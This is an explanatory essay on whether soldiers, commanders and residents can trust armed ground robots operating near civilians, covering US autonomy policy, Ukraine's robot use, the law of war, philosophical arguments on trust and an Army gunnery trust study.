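# Trust in autonomous systems for ground combat: what soldiers need to rely on robots among civilians

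## Armed ground robots and the rules for using them near civilians

An armed ground robot is an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) that carries a weapon, most often a machine gun or an explosive charge. Most today are remote-controlled by a soldier at a distance, the operator, who steers using the vehicle's cameras and makes every decision to shoot. Some can drive or pick out possible targets without help, and armies are paying for models that will do more. Soldiers who work beside such a robot have to trust it to some degree, which means being willing to depend on it when its failure could harm someone. Among civilians, relying on the robot raises a legal question as well as a technical one, because the law of war protects people who are not fighting, regardless of the weapon used.

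Suppose an infantry squad has to cross a street in a town where enemy fighters hold some of the houses and residents still live in others. The squad leader has sent a tracked robot with a machine gun ahead to cover the junction. Eighty metres away, two men come out of a house, one of them carrying something long. The squad may lose someone if the object is a rifle and the robot holds its fire, but it will have killed a civilian if the object is a pipe and the robot fires. The squad leader has to decide how far to rely on the robot before knowing what the man is carrying, and that decision depends largely on whether a person or the robot decides when to fire.

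### Who or what decides to fire

With a remote-controlled robot, the operator sees the two men on a screen and decides whether to shoot. If the robot's camera, gun mount or data link works badly, the operator may see too little or shoot too late. Software can take over parts of the job. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the three levels of autonomy that the US military uses. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may track and hit them by itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects targets and fires while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon does the same with nobody watching. On the street, a semi-autonomous robot could keep its gun on the man the operator had picked as he ran for the next doorway. A supervised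 robot would pick the man itself, and the operator might have a second or two to notice the pipe and call off the shot.

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). This includes supervised weapons, which can fire without operator input even though an operator can override them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive categorizes weapons by the operator's role, with little regard for how advanced the machine is. Lundgren and Wood (2026) observe in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the definition therefore includes landmines and missile interceptors that armies have had for decades. They also note that a UN expert group has agreed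 on a similar definition for lethal autonomous weapons.

How autonomously a machine operates depends partly on how people choose to use it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an aerial drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to the manufacturer's chief executive in 2023, its operators still made the final decision on each attack. The same could be true of a ground robot, and a soldier cannot tell by looking at one whether a person or the machine will decide to shoot.

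*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that US policy does not require a person to approve every shot, although many people assume it does. The US directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no formal definition. US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the setting. An older text of the directive, from the Department of Defense, set two specific limits relevant to robots near civilians. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost its link to the operator, it was not to choose new targets. Supervised weapons that defended bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks were not to select people as targets.

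These rules are changing. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* summarises October 1 guidance to the US Army, which calls for faster fielding of autonomous systems, including combat vehicles, by fiscal year 2028.

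### Ground robots in Ukraine in 2026

Ukraine has the most experience with ground robots in combat. Its Defence Ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026, 25,143 in August and 111,377 over the eight months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. On most of these missions, the robots carried ammunition, food and water forward or brought wounded soldiers back.

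Combat is a small part of ground robots' work. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 95 per cent of tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. These figures cover only one brigade. If the same share held across the army, there would have been about 500 combat missions in August, yet UNITED24 Media writes only of "dozens" of assaults so far. Either the brigade uses its robots for combat more than others do, or the combat figure includes many tasks other than assaults, such as laying mines and guarding positions.

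Kyiv Post relays an account, confirmed by a commander, of a robot with a .50-calibre machine gun that held a section of the front for 45 days with no infantry beside it. In July 2026 an unmanned boat landed a machine-gun robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. The robot engaged targets there, according to Bidochko. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, describes how operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots, each with a large-calibre machine gun, to kill five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and hidden in a few small buildings north of Dobropillya. This case is the closest of the three to the street in the example, though Noone mentions no residents.

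Ukraine's Third Army Corps aims to replace about a third of its frontline troops with unmanned systems by the end of 2026, according to Reuters reporting cited by Mint. But The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield* reports that one Ukrainian battalion found its evacuation robots failed to reach the wounded in four out of five cases. Terrain is also an obstacle, since infantry can climb and wade where a tracked vehicle gets stuck.

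People still make most of the decisions to fire. In Vitaly Shevchenko's BBC report of March 2026, available on Graphic Online as *Armed robots take to the battlefield in Ukraine war*, a tank battalion's deputy commander with the callsign Afghan says that Ukrainian robots can move by themselves and detect the enemy, but an operator decides whether to open fire because "robots can misidentify the wrong person or attack a civilian". He described many of the limits as self-imposed, for reasons of ethics and law. DroneXL (2026) states that every armed ground robot Ukraine has deployed needs a person to authorise lethal force, while the BBC report more cautiously says "most cases".

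Reliance on a radio link creates the pressure to loosen this arrangement. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that an operator must stay connected to the vehicle at all times and that an enemy can jam the signal. Ukrainian units avoid much of the jamming with Starlink satellite terminals. If Russia finds a cheap way to block those, Noone writes, one answer would be full autonomy, although even drones with the latest machine vision struggle to cross churned-up ground. The Ukrainian manufacturer Devdroid told the BBC that it hopes to build robots that travel to a place, watch for advancing soldiers, engage them if necessary and drive home.

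At least one aerial drone may already have chosen its own target. A Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, killing three civilians. It had a small onboard computer and no radio antenna, and Ukrainian investigators concluded that it chose its final target itself. The account rests on the findings of one side in the war, and appears in TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*, which cites the New York Times. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by contrast, maintains that no one has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, and names Russia's V2U as the closest.

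The war in Ukraine provides limited evidence about how ground robots perform among civilians. Drones have made a belt 20 to 25 kilometres deep along the front deadly to enter, and most of the people who lived there have gone.

### Four rules of the law of war

The law on using armed ground robots near civilians predates the robots. Its main rules appear in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and they also bind states outside the protocol as customary law.

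Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians as such. It allows soldiers to shoot a man who is firing at them from a doorway, but not a resident who is holding a pipe. A civilian who picks up a rifle loses protection for as long as he takes a direct part in the fighting. Even people find this rule hard to apply. Soldiers whom DW visited in March 2026 had a report that a civilian vehicle had stopped for a few minutes by a clump of trees. The driver might have been bringing supplies to hidden Russian infantry, or might have stopped for some ordinary reason.

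Under the proportionality rule, even an attack on a military target is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If a lone gunman is firing from the top floor of a block of flats while families shelter in the cellar, firing a few aimed rounds at his window may well be lawful. Driving a robot full of anti-tank mines into the stairwell to bring down the building would almost certainly be unlawful. The law sets no number of civilian deaths that counts as excessive. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect at the time, not on how much harm it turns out to cause.

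Precautions in attack are the steps that attackers must take, where feasible, to spare civilians. They must check what the target is, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm, give warning when circumstances allow, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. On the street, the operator might hold fire and drive the robot a few metres to the left for a better view of the long object. A robot could make this duty easier to meet because it can wait without putting anyone inside it at risk, though the squad behind it may be less able to wait.

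Fighters who have surrendered, been captured or been left helpless by wounds are hors de combat, French for "out of the fight", and nobody may attack them unless they resume fighting or try to escape. In January 2026, three Russian soldiers near Lyman surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot, according to the Lowy Institute. Once they had clearly surrendered, the operator was no longer allowed to shoot them. UNITED24 Media reports that some Ukrainian robots carry a two-way speaker through which the operator can tell enemy soldiers to surrender. A robot without an operator would have to recognise raised hands or a white cloth from its sensors alone.

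All four rules apply to the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. States must also review the legality of every new weapon before using it. Greater autonomy leaves these duties with people but changes when they can carry them out. The operator of a remote-controlled robot can see the man in the doorway while judging whether he is a lawful target, but someone who switches on an autonomous weapon has to make that judgment beforehand, without knowing who will be there.

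### Whose trust matters

The operator depends on the robot most directly, and needs a clear picture, a gun that points where the screen shows, and a link that holds. With more software on board, the operator also relies on the labels that the software gives to the people it detects. The operator's own safety is not at stake. If the enemy destroys the machine, its crew are some way off and unhurt, as Ukrainska Pravda (2026) notes, and a wrong shot harms someone else.

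Armed robots may also endanger soldiers on their own side. Soldiers who advance beside a robot have to trust both the machine and an operator they may never have met, and they rarely have a say in how either is set up. In an interview for GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an analyst described recognition software that had classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, but those who saw the mistake concluded that they could not hand such decisions to a machine. By this account, humans make the decision to fire more for safety than for ethics, which is slightly at odds with what the deputy commander told the BBC. US Senator Gallego (2026) also wrote to ask how the updated directive would keep autonomous weapons from firing on American troops.

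A commander may never see the robot and has to rely on test results, the maker's assurances and operators' reports. The commander still answers for the attack, because the White House memorandum keeps commanders accountable at every level. Just Security describes how an order can become outdated. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers each tank the drones might then hunt down. In a town, residents could also come up from their cellars during those 20 minutes.

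Those residents have the most to lose and the least information about the robot. They did not choose it, know nothing of its test record and cannot tell from a window whether a person is steering it. Yet they must guess how it will behave whenever they decide whether to fetch water or stay indoors. Their interests can also conflict with those of nearby soldiers. A robot that shoots early at anyone holding a long object might reassure the squad behind it, but residents could not safely carry a pipe in the street.

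## What it means to trust a weapon that chooses its own actions

Soldiers, commanders and residents may all have to depend on the same armed robot, whether or not they trust it. Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the other two. Trust is the willingness to depend on the robot, reliance is the act of depending on it, and trustworthiness is how well it does its job in the conditions where soldiers use it.

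Reliance, trust and trustworthiness can each occur without the other two. A wounded soldier in a cellar may rely on an evacuation robot because nobody can carry him out, even though he has heard that such robots usually fail to arrive, as one Ukrainian battalion found. He does not trust the robot, and it is not trustworthy. A squad leader who has seen a robot perform faultlessly on a firing range may trust it enough to send it into a town, where its software would mistake pipes for rifles. That trust is misplaced, and the squad leader is not relying on the robot until the order goes out. Another unit may leave a trustworthy robot in its crate, neither trusting it nor relying on it, because the soldiers remember an earlier model that broke down.

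*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes a survey by Schneider and MacDonald in which controllers who direct air support for ground troops tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones. Other military personnel dispute that this reflects attitudes in the field, and the preference does not show that the drones deserved more trust. The same work describes people using automated flight systems who missed problems unless the system alerted them, and who tended to follow the system even when their training suggested that the plane was in danger. Neither example involves ground robots.

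An army can order soldiers to rely on a robot, and engineers can make it more trustworthy, but neither step guarantees that soldiers will trust it.

### Roff and Danks's argument

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that soldiers currently have no way to develop the kind of trust that an autonomous weapon requires. They have an advanced weapon in mind. In a set of slides on the same argument, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they describe a machine that selects and attacks targets by itself, responds to changes in its surroundings and makes plans that go beyond its immediate goal. They expected such machines in the near future. Their argument runs as follows:

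1. Soldiers can trust equipment if it is predictable and reliable in known conditions. They need to know what it will do, and the only "why" is mechanical.
2. Soldiers have to trust one another in conditions that no training covered. For that, they need to understand why a comrade acts as he does.
3. An autonomous weapon can behave in new ways in familiar conditions and adapt to unfamiliar ones, so soldiers cannot be sure what it will do.
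4. It does not have human beliefs, desires or reasons, and soldiers are unlikely to know what it has instead, so they cannot fall back on knowing why.
5. Soldiers therefore cannot trust it either as equipment or as a comrade, and the more autonomous it is, the less they can trust it.

Roff and Danks call the trust that suits equipment "thin" and the trust between comrades "thick". On the street with the two men, a child might run towards the one holding the pipe. The squad may never have rehearsed that, but the squad leader can guess what a rifleman will do, because the rifleman does not want to kill a child. The squad leader cannot predict the robot's actions in this way, because it has no such motive.

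The claim about equipment is sound, but soldiers need less predictability than it might suggest. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who gives the order does not know how the robot will move through the room or whom it will count as hostile. Soldiers hardly care about the robot's route, provided that it does not shoot a family in the room. Danks himself says that the robot's actions should be predictable in relation to what the person intended. If so, autonomy reduces trust mainly when software takes over a choice that soldiers care about. Software that steadies the gun or finds a way round rubble might well increase trust.

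The claim about comrades is more open to dispute. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that people are opaque too. Soldiers cannot see into a comrade's mind, yet they trust one another all the time. US Army doctrine defines mutual trust as shared confidence that commanders, subordinates and partners are dependable and competent, but does not mention their reasons for acting. A new replacement will get some trust before anyone in the squad knows what he is like.

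Roff and Danks could answer that the squad already understands a good deal about the replacement. He has had similar training, is afraid of dying, and presumably does not want to shoot a child. Soldiers can assume this much about almost any new comrade, though not about software, and the assumption helps them guess what he will do in a situation nobody rehearsed. Wood seems right that trust does not require seeing the inner workings, but soldiers can still learn something from shared human motives that they cannot learn from a good test record.

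Whether an autonomous weapon denies soldiers both kinds of knowledge depends on the weapon. Roff and Danks distinguish a machine that makes its own plans from one that also learns. If the software stays fixed once the robot is in the field, soldiers can at least gain experience with the same machine. Wood imagines an opaque weapon that works as intended in a great many test conditions and always holds back when the target is unclear. Soldiers could reasonably consider it capable, reliable and even, somewhat awkwardly, ethical, without knowing how it works.

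Such a record helps only if the weapon can tell when conditions have changed. Danks says in the interview that engineers are good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but that these systems are not necessarily good at working out which context they are in. Software has improved a great deal since he spoke some years ago, but the problem remains in a town that was deserted yesterday and has people in its cellars today. Danks also expects opponents to look for ways to trick weapons, similar to the pieces of tape that made driverless-car software read a stop sign as a speed limit.

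Soldiers may also be able to learn something about why a weapon acts. Danks suggests that they need to understand what the system prioritises and which actions it can take, which is much less than understanding a mind. Even this may be difficult for the most complex machines. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes weapons so complex that people might have to guess, case by case, at the "reasons" for what they do.

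One proposed remedy is software that explains its own outputs. British defence rules of November 2024 call for AI systems whose workings operators can understand. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card for British defence projects, describes such transparency as crucial to the deeper kind of trust. Wood is more doubtful, arguing that systems with explanations can be just as opaque in practice and that an explanation is useful only to someone who already trusts it. If the robot's screen shows "rifle, high confidence" above a man with a pipe, the operator may trust the robot less afterwards than if it had shown nothing.

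The argument supports the claim that soldiers have little basis for trusting a weapon to choose human targets in conditions unlike those in which they have seen it work, but not the broader claim that more autonomy means less trust. Roff and Danks limit their conclusion to near-future weapons and to current training and practice. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* similarly reports that US service members trust machines more when people supervise them.

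Low trust may also be the right response. Danks notes that the person who deploys the weapon will be held responsible for its failures, so armed forces have good reason not to use it unless they trust it. McFarland explains that trusting an AI system means accepting some uncertainty about what it will do, whereas legal discussions are mostly about whether people can control it. A squad leader who trusted the robot would still have a legal duty to check what it was about to attack.

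### Performance trust and moral trust

Soldiers who understand a weapon perfectly still need some confidence that it will act acceptably before they can trust it. A squad may know exactly what an enemy sniper will do and why, but they do not trust him.

Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe a questionnaire that covers both ability and morality. They started with 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest". Participants rated whether each had more to do with trusting someone to complete a task or not to put them at risk. Malle and Ullman expected two groups of words but found four, which they labelled capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. The first two belong to performance trust and the last two to moral trust.

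In the 16-item version of the scale, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), people rate a robot on words such as "consistent" and "competent" for performance trust, and "principled" and "candid" for moral trust. Malle and Ullman later added benevolence as a fifth group, after 92 people sorted 41 terms into unlabeled bins.

The broad division between performance trust and moral trust has better support than the finer ones. When people rate a particular robot or person, their scores on the separate scales tend to rise and fall together, and statistical analyses usually find only two groups of scales. A laboratory experiment in Denmark hints that one kind of trust can change without the other. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), participants interacted with a humanoid robot 32 centimetres tall, which a person controlled behind the scenes.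 After the robot did something meant to damage their trust, moral trust fell significantly, while performance trust showed no significant change. But technical problems left usable data from only 14 of the 24 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a real change in performance trust. Results from a small robot in a laboratory also may not apply to a tracked vehicle armed with a machine gun.

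Wood applies the division to weapons. Suppose a system finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons onto them almost every time, but ignores the civilians beside them. Soldiers would have good grounds for performance trust. Yet the system would attack a truck next to a bread queue as readily as one in an empty field, even where the proportionality rule forbade the attack. Suppose a second system holds back when it detects people near the target. It destroys fewer vehicles, so it seems less reliable, but soldiers have more reason to trust it morally.

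Wood concludes that it makes no sense to ask which of the two is more trustworthy overall. Trustworthiness also depends on the mission. A regular unit at war with another army might trust a highly lethal drone that a peacekeeping force would not want near it.

The squad needs a second kind of trust even if the first system's task is redefined as destroying vehicles only when the attack is lawful. By that definition, the system performs terribly. The definition makes sense for design, because engineers can build restraint into a machine only as one more thing it has to do well. It also fits Wood's separate view that reliability depends on the context and the user. But someone still has to choose the task, and the squad has to believe what the army and the manufacturer tell them about it. If the manufacturer has hidden the results of a failed test, the squad's moral trust in the manufacturer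 was misplaced, even if the robot shoots well.

It is doubtful that people can place moral trust in the robot itself. Malle and Ullman let people answer "Does Not Fit" to any item on their trust questionnaire, and people do so more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes trust in AI as a set of expectations about behaviour, without reference to intentions or morality. It adds that securing this trust will require changes to command structures, culture and leadership as well as good performance. Wood accepts that people might call a restrained weapon ethical but finds it unclear how an AI could be sincere. Programmers can make it show signs of sincerity, but soldiers may see those signs as just more programming.

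One reason for the doubt is philosophical. Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marine, distinguishes predicting how something will behave from trusting someone to take one's interests into account. Only the second leaves a person open to betrayal. A robot whose gun jams has not betrayed its squad, as a comrade who ran away would have. On this view, soldiers can have confidence in a robot's performance, but they can place moral trust only in the people who built and sent it.

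### The handler model

In their slides, Roff and Danks suggest three ways to build trust, all of which may be necessary. The army could give each weapon a specialist handler, as it does with animals. It could train the whole unit with the weapon, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Or it could change how it develops and buys weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses.

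Military dogs are a useful comparison for autonomous weapons. A military dog is neither equipment nor a human comrade. It sometimes surprises its handler, and nobody can ask it for its reasons. Soldiers still work beside dogs where a mistake could kill someone, because handler and dog have trained together for a long time and the handler answers for what the dog does. Baker (2021), in *The Robot Dogs of War*, compares autonomous weapons with both military dogs and mercenaries, and considers these comparisons more useful than science fiction.

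Wood develops the idea much further. A dog is a better match for an autonomous weapon than a child soldier or a centaur, because people can train a dog thoroughly but it can still disobey. Wood objects to other writers' comparison with child soldiers because children at war are far less predictable than any weapon an army should accept, and because using them is a grave wrong in itself. The popular image of the centaur, half human and half horse, suits a machine that extends what a person is doing, but not one that may do something the person never intended.

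Wood argues that trust comes mainly from familiarity. A tank commander may sense that something is wrong with the vehicle before being able to say what. Handlers would develop a similar feel for a weapon by staying with it from training onwards. They would see the data that engineers use to train the software, watch its mistakes and try to trick or break it. A handler who had seen the weapon mistake crutches for rifles would know to keep it away from the street outside a hospital.

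In the field, a superior could give the handler a task, but the handler would decide whether the weapon could lawfully carry it out there. The handler would also have to stop an attack that put too many civilians at risk. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining.

One advantage of the model is that this would make it clearer who is responsible. But handlers can fairly be held responsible only for what they had some chance of foreseeing and preventing. Danks argues in the interview that the most important decision comes before the mission starts, when a person can look at the weapon and its surroundings and approve or refuse its use. An off switch would be of limited use because the enemy would try to use it too, and it may be impossible to recall the weapon once it has left.

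Wood calls the model a sketch, and there is little evidence that handlers' instincts would be accurate. Wood compares pet owners with animal psychologists, who know more about why animals behave as they do but may trust a particular dog less than its owner does. But Wood concedes in a footnote that owners are not always better at predicting what their animals will do, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. An owner can feel at ease with a dog without knowing when it will bite. A handler could likewise trust a robot that isn't trustworthy, and might be slower than others to notice because of that confidence.

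Robots may also give less warning of their mistakes than dogs do, which matters among civilians. A dog usually errs out of fear or excitement, and its handler can often see the mistake coming in the way it stands or pulls at the lead. A robot's mistakes come from faulty code, jamming or bad training data, and the robot may look the same when its software mistakes a pipe for a rifle as when it identifies the object correctly.

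A dog's mistake affects one patrol, but Wood points out that networked weapons can share a fault, so the same mistake could occur on many streets at once. A dog's mistake is also more likely to be a reaction to a particular moment, whereas a robot's may be a sign of a much larger failing in the system.

Software updates are a further difficulty. A dog changes little from one day to the next, but engineers can change a robot's software overnight without changing its appearance. The handler's months of experience will then have been with an earlier version. Wood would give handlers a say in retraining, which might at least warn them of the change. They would still have to learn how the new version behaves, and an army that needs to counter a new kind of jamming by next week may not give them the time.

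Soldiers can also become too attached to machines. Wood cites a 2009 news story about bomb-disposal robots much simpler than autonomous weapons. One soldier, in tears, brought in a damaged robot and asked whether the workshop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover one. A main purpose of military robots is to take risks in place of people, so a soldier who risks his life for one defeats that purpose.

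Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and treating the vehicle as disposable, loading the same program into a replacement when one is lost. That would work best if the vehicles were nearly identical. Wood also stresses that an animal's body shapes what it can do, and a different camera or a heavier gun must likewise change what a robot can do.

Wood also wants handlers to see these systems as collaborators, while admitting that they are not agents, at least not yet. The aim is to keep soldiers alert in case the weapon does something unexpected. But soldiers would have to treat a machine as a partner without valuing it as one, and the soldier who wept over Scooby-Doo suggests how hard that could be.

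The handler model mostly benefits the handler. Other squad members benefit only if they also train with the weapon. Roff and Danks therefore propose training for the whole unit, but residents get no training with the weapon.

### Whether residents can trust a force that sends robots

Simpson argued in 2011 that residents would have good reason not to trust an army made up mainly of robots. He was writing about counter-insurgency, in which soldiers fight an enemy hidden among the population. He held that soldiers cannot win such a fight without the people's trust, and he gave two reasons why robots would fail to gain it.

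Residents have to believe that the soldiers nearby will take their interests into account, even in situations no rule anticipated. For Simpson, the most important kind of trust usually depends on evidence of the other party's good motives. A robot has no motives, and if it follows rules blindly it will sometimes do things that people would see as terrible judgement. If engineers built robots with real motives, people would begin to care about them and hold them morally responsible, and sending them to die would then be no better than sending human soldiers.

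Simpson's other reason is that sending robots affects how residents judge the government's commitment. A government shows that it takes the war seriously by risking its own soldiers. If it sends machines instead, it loses little by leaving, so a shopkeeper who informs on insurgents may find next month that the robots have gone and the insurgents are back.

Critics have replied that residents seldom know a foreign soldier's character either. Residents may cooperate because patrols have behaved decently so far, or because they expect the army to punish soldiers who abuse them. A robot could also earn confidence by behaving well, but nobody can punish it. In a podcast transcript published by the US Department of Defense, a speaker notes that machines will feel no regret and will never stand trial for war crimes. Residents who rely on the prospect of punishment would therefore have to trust that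 the people behind the robot will face it, though they will probably never see those people.

People could also interpret the choice to send robots in more than one way. A government that lost fewer soldiers might face less pressure to withdraw, and so might stay longer. If the robots proved more careful than frightened young soldiers, residents might resent an army that did not use them. Settling this would take research among people who have lived with such a force, and their views would probably differ with their history and their previous experience of that army.

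Simpson's worry about character is weaker for the remote-controlled robots now in use, because their operators have motives and a conscience, although residents cannot see the operators' faces. His worry about commitment applies almost in full, because the operators are safe. Ukraine is a poor test of either worry, since its army is defending its own country and most residents have left the front. Putting a person in front of the machine may not help much. The speaker in the podcast imagines asking a soldier at a checkpoint what he is doing there and being told that a computer sent him. The speaker thinks this would probably damage efforts to win people over in an occupied territory.

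Simpson's argument was about whether robots could win such wars, and it does not imply that using them is always wrong. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) later defended autonomous weapons as morally permissible.

### Political choices behind the language of trust

Residents might ask why there is an armed robot in their street at all, which is a more basic question than whether it is trustworthy. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) argues that the language of trust helps armed forces avoid such questions. The article examines British, American and Australian military documents on robots and AI, and finds that they treat trust and ethics mainly as problems to solve in order to adopt the technology, and neglect whom the armed forces will use the weapons against and why.

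Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy set the immediate challenge of keeping ethical issues and questions of trust from impeding the legitimate, responsible development of AI. The Australian Army published a diagram in which "Trusted Autonomy" eventually replaces existing vehicles and equipment, as though trust were certain to develop by then. American and Australian documents also contrast their countries' concern for trust with the laxer standards expected of adversaries. Such statements make it easy to treat a soldier's distrust of a weapon as an obstacle to its adoption, when it might be a sound judgement about the weapon or the mission.

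The word "trust" also covers different aims. According to *Trust by Design?*, armed forces want systems that soldiers will use and commanders can rely on, while diplomats want arrangements that prevent accidents and reassure adversaries. A weapon that its own squad trusts could still alarm an adversary.

The criticism has some force against the handler model. Wood assumes that armies will field opaque weapons and asks how soldiers can work with them responsibly. Even an excellent handler has no say in whether the army should be fighting in that town. But the political question does not replace the practical one, because once the robot is at the junction, the squad leader still has to decide how far to rely on it. *Trusting technology to wage war* is also a study of language and does not trace whether that language has changed any decision about which weapons to buy or where to send them.

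## How soldiers come to trust or distrust a robot

Soldiers usually have an opinion of a robot before they see it work. Some are wary of machines in general, and others have heard from another squad that this model loses its link near tall buildings. Once they work with the robot, they judge it by what it gets right and wrong, and by anything its screen shows about why it stopped or turned. Their situation matters too, because a squad under fire may accept help it would turn down on an exercise. At the junction, the squad leader might still hesitate after watching the robot work well all week, because the squad's most experienced corporal calls it a death trap.

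### Which influences matter most

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies published between 1996 and 2010 to estimate how strongly different factors affect trust. Ten papers reported correlations, which run from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The robot's performance, such as how often it failed or raised false alarms, had a correlation of 0.34 with trust. The correlation was 0.11 for the surroundings, including the team and task, 0.09 for the characteristics of the person, and only 0.03 for other features of the robot, such as its personality or resemblance to a human.

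Across eleven papers reporting experiments that compared groups of people, the robot's performance changed trust by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings vary.) The robot's other features and the surroundings each had an effect of 0.47, and personal characteristics had almost none.

Performance seems to matter most, but only two of the experiments that Hancock and colleagues pooled tested it. Two experiments also tested personal characteristics. One found virtually no effect and the other a large one, so the role of a soldier's disposition remains largely unknown. Hancock and colleagues found hardly any research on training, workload or earlier experience with robots. Several of the studies they pooled were about household or social robots, and nearly all measured trust with a questionnaire after a single encounter. People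 who report trusting a robot may still take over the controls at its first odd movement.

Two military cases in the same review show how much soldiers' attitudes to robots can differ. A bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the US medal for the wounded. In 2007 the US Army sent an armed robot called SWORDS to Iraq. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to behave safely. An unexpected movement is more dangerous in an armed robot than in a bomb-disposal robot because it could kill someone in the squad. Hancock and colleagues add that some robots stay in their boxes because of a bad reputation, and that operators almost always refuse to use a robot if its risks seem greater than its benefits.

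### Four crews at Fort Carson

In 2020 the US Army tested armed robotic vehicles with live ammunition at Fort Carson, Colorado. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports how well the crews shot and how far they trusted the machines. The soldiers came from a single platoon. Four ran two crewed command vehicles, which were modified armoured vehicles with extra cameras and displays. Another eight worked inside these as operators and gunners of the robotic vehicles. All of the soldiers trained in simulation before training on the real vehicles.

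Four robot crews took part in the gunnery test. Experienced evaluators scored each crew out of 100 on each of seven engagements, with 70 needed to qualify. The reported totals were 299, 600, 684 and 685 out of 700, though the 684 appears to be an error, because that crew's seven scores add up to 689. The two best crews qualified on every engagement. The crew with 600 points scored zero on the first engagement and 100 on each of the other six. The weakest crew, which was also the least experienced, qualified on only three because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

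The crews also rated their agreement with statements about the robotic vehicle on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point. All the average ratings were below 4:

| Statement about the vehicle | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Capable of working autonomously | 1.43 | 2.00 |

Crews could shoot well with a vehicle they distrusted because they chose to do many tasks by hand, despite substantial training on the automated functions. A crew that found and hit its targets manually could score 100 even if it thought the self-driving software was useless. Consistent with this, the transcripts show that higher-scoring crews used more words about seeing and hearing, such as "look" and "saw", so good scores probably depended a lot on how well the soldiers kept each other informed.

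In discussions after the exercises, the soldiers also raised specific complaints. They doubted the system's safety and reliability. The displays had technical faults, and when something failed, the system did not always show clearly what had gone wrong. In autonomous mode the vehicle could travel only at limited speed, partly for safety. These problems would not necessarily have lowered a crew's score by much, particularly since six of the seven engagements were defensive.

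Operators trusted the vehicle less than gunners did, perhaps because they dealt with its driving more directly. The gunners also rated the vehicle's autonomy low, although they had not used it to drive. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. The crews of the command vehicles, who had little to do with driving or firing the robots, gave the lowest ratings in a separate questionnaire about the technology. Infantry walking beside a robot would be in a similar position, with no controls and only the operator to tell them how it is behaving.

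These results come from very few soldiers, and their vehicles were prototypes with many unfinished features. A later model might earn much better ratings.

The squad leader at the junction could learn little from even a perfect gunnery score about how a crew would behave near civilians. The evaluators scored crews on how quickly they engaged their targets, so a crew that waited for a better look would lose points. On the street, the law may require that wait. Brewer and colleagues describe no targets that the crews had to recognise as civilians and leave alone, so a crew could score 700 without having to tell a pipe from a rifle. The test also did not show whether software could choose targets lawfully.

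### What happens after a mistake

Many engineers hope that soldiers will trust a robot more if it explains its actions. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes a test of this idea using a simulated team of soldiers and a small ground robot. Participants watched the team cross a training course and rated the robot. The simulated soldiers always responded correctly, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted events and did the wrong thing. It always gave its reasons and the outcome it predicted, and in some trials it also showed the underlying logic.

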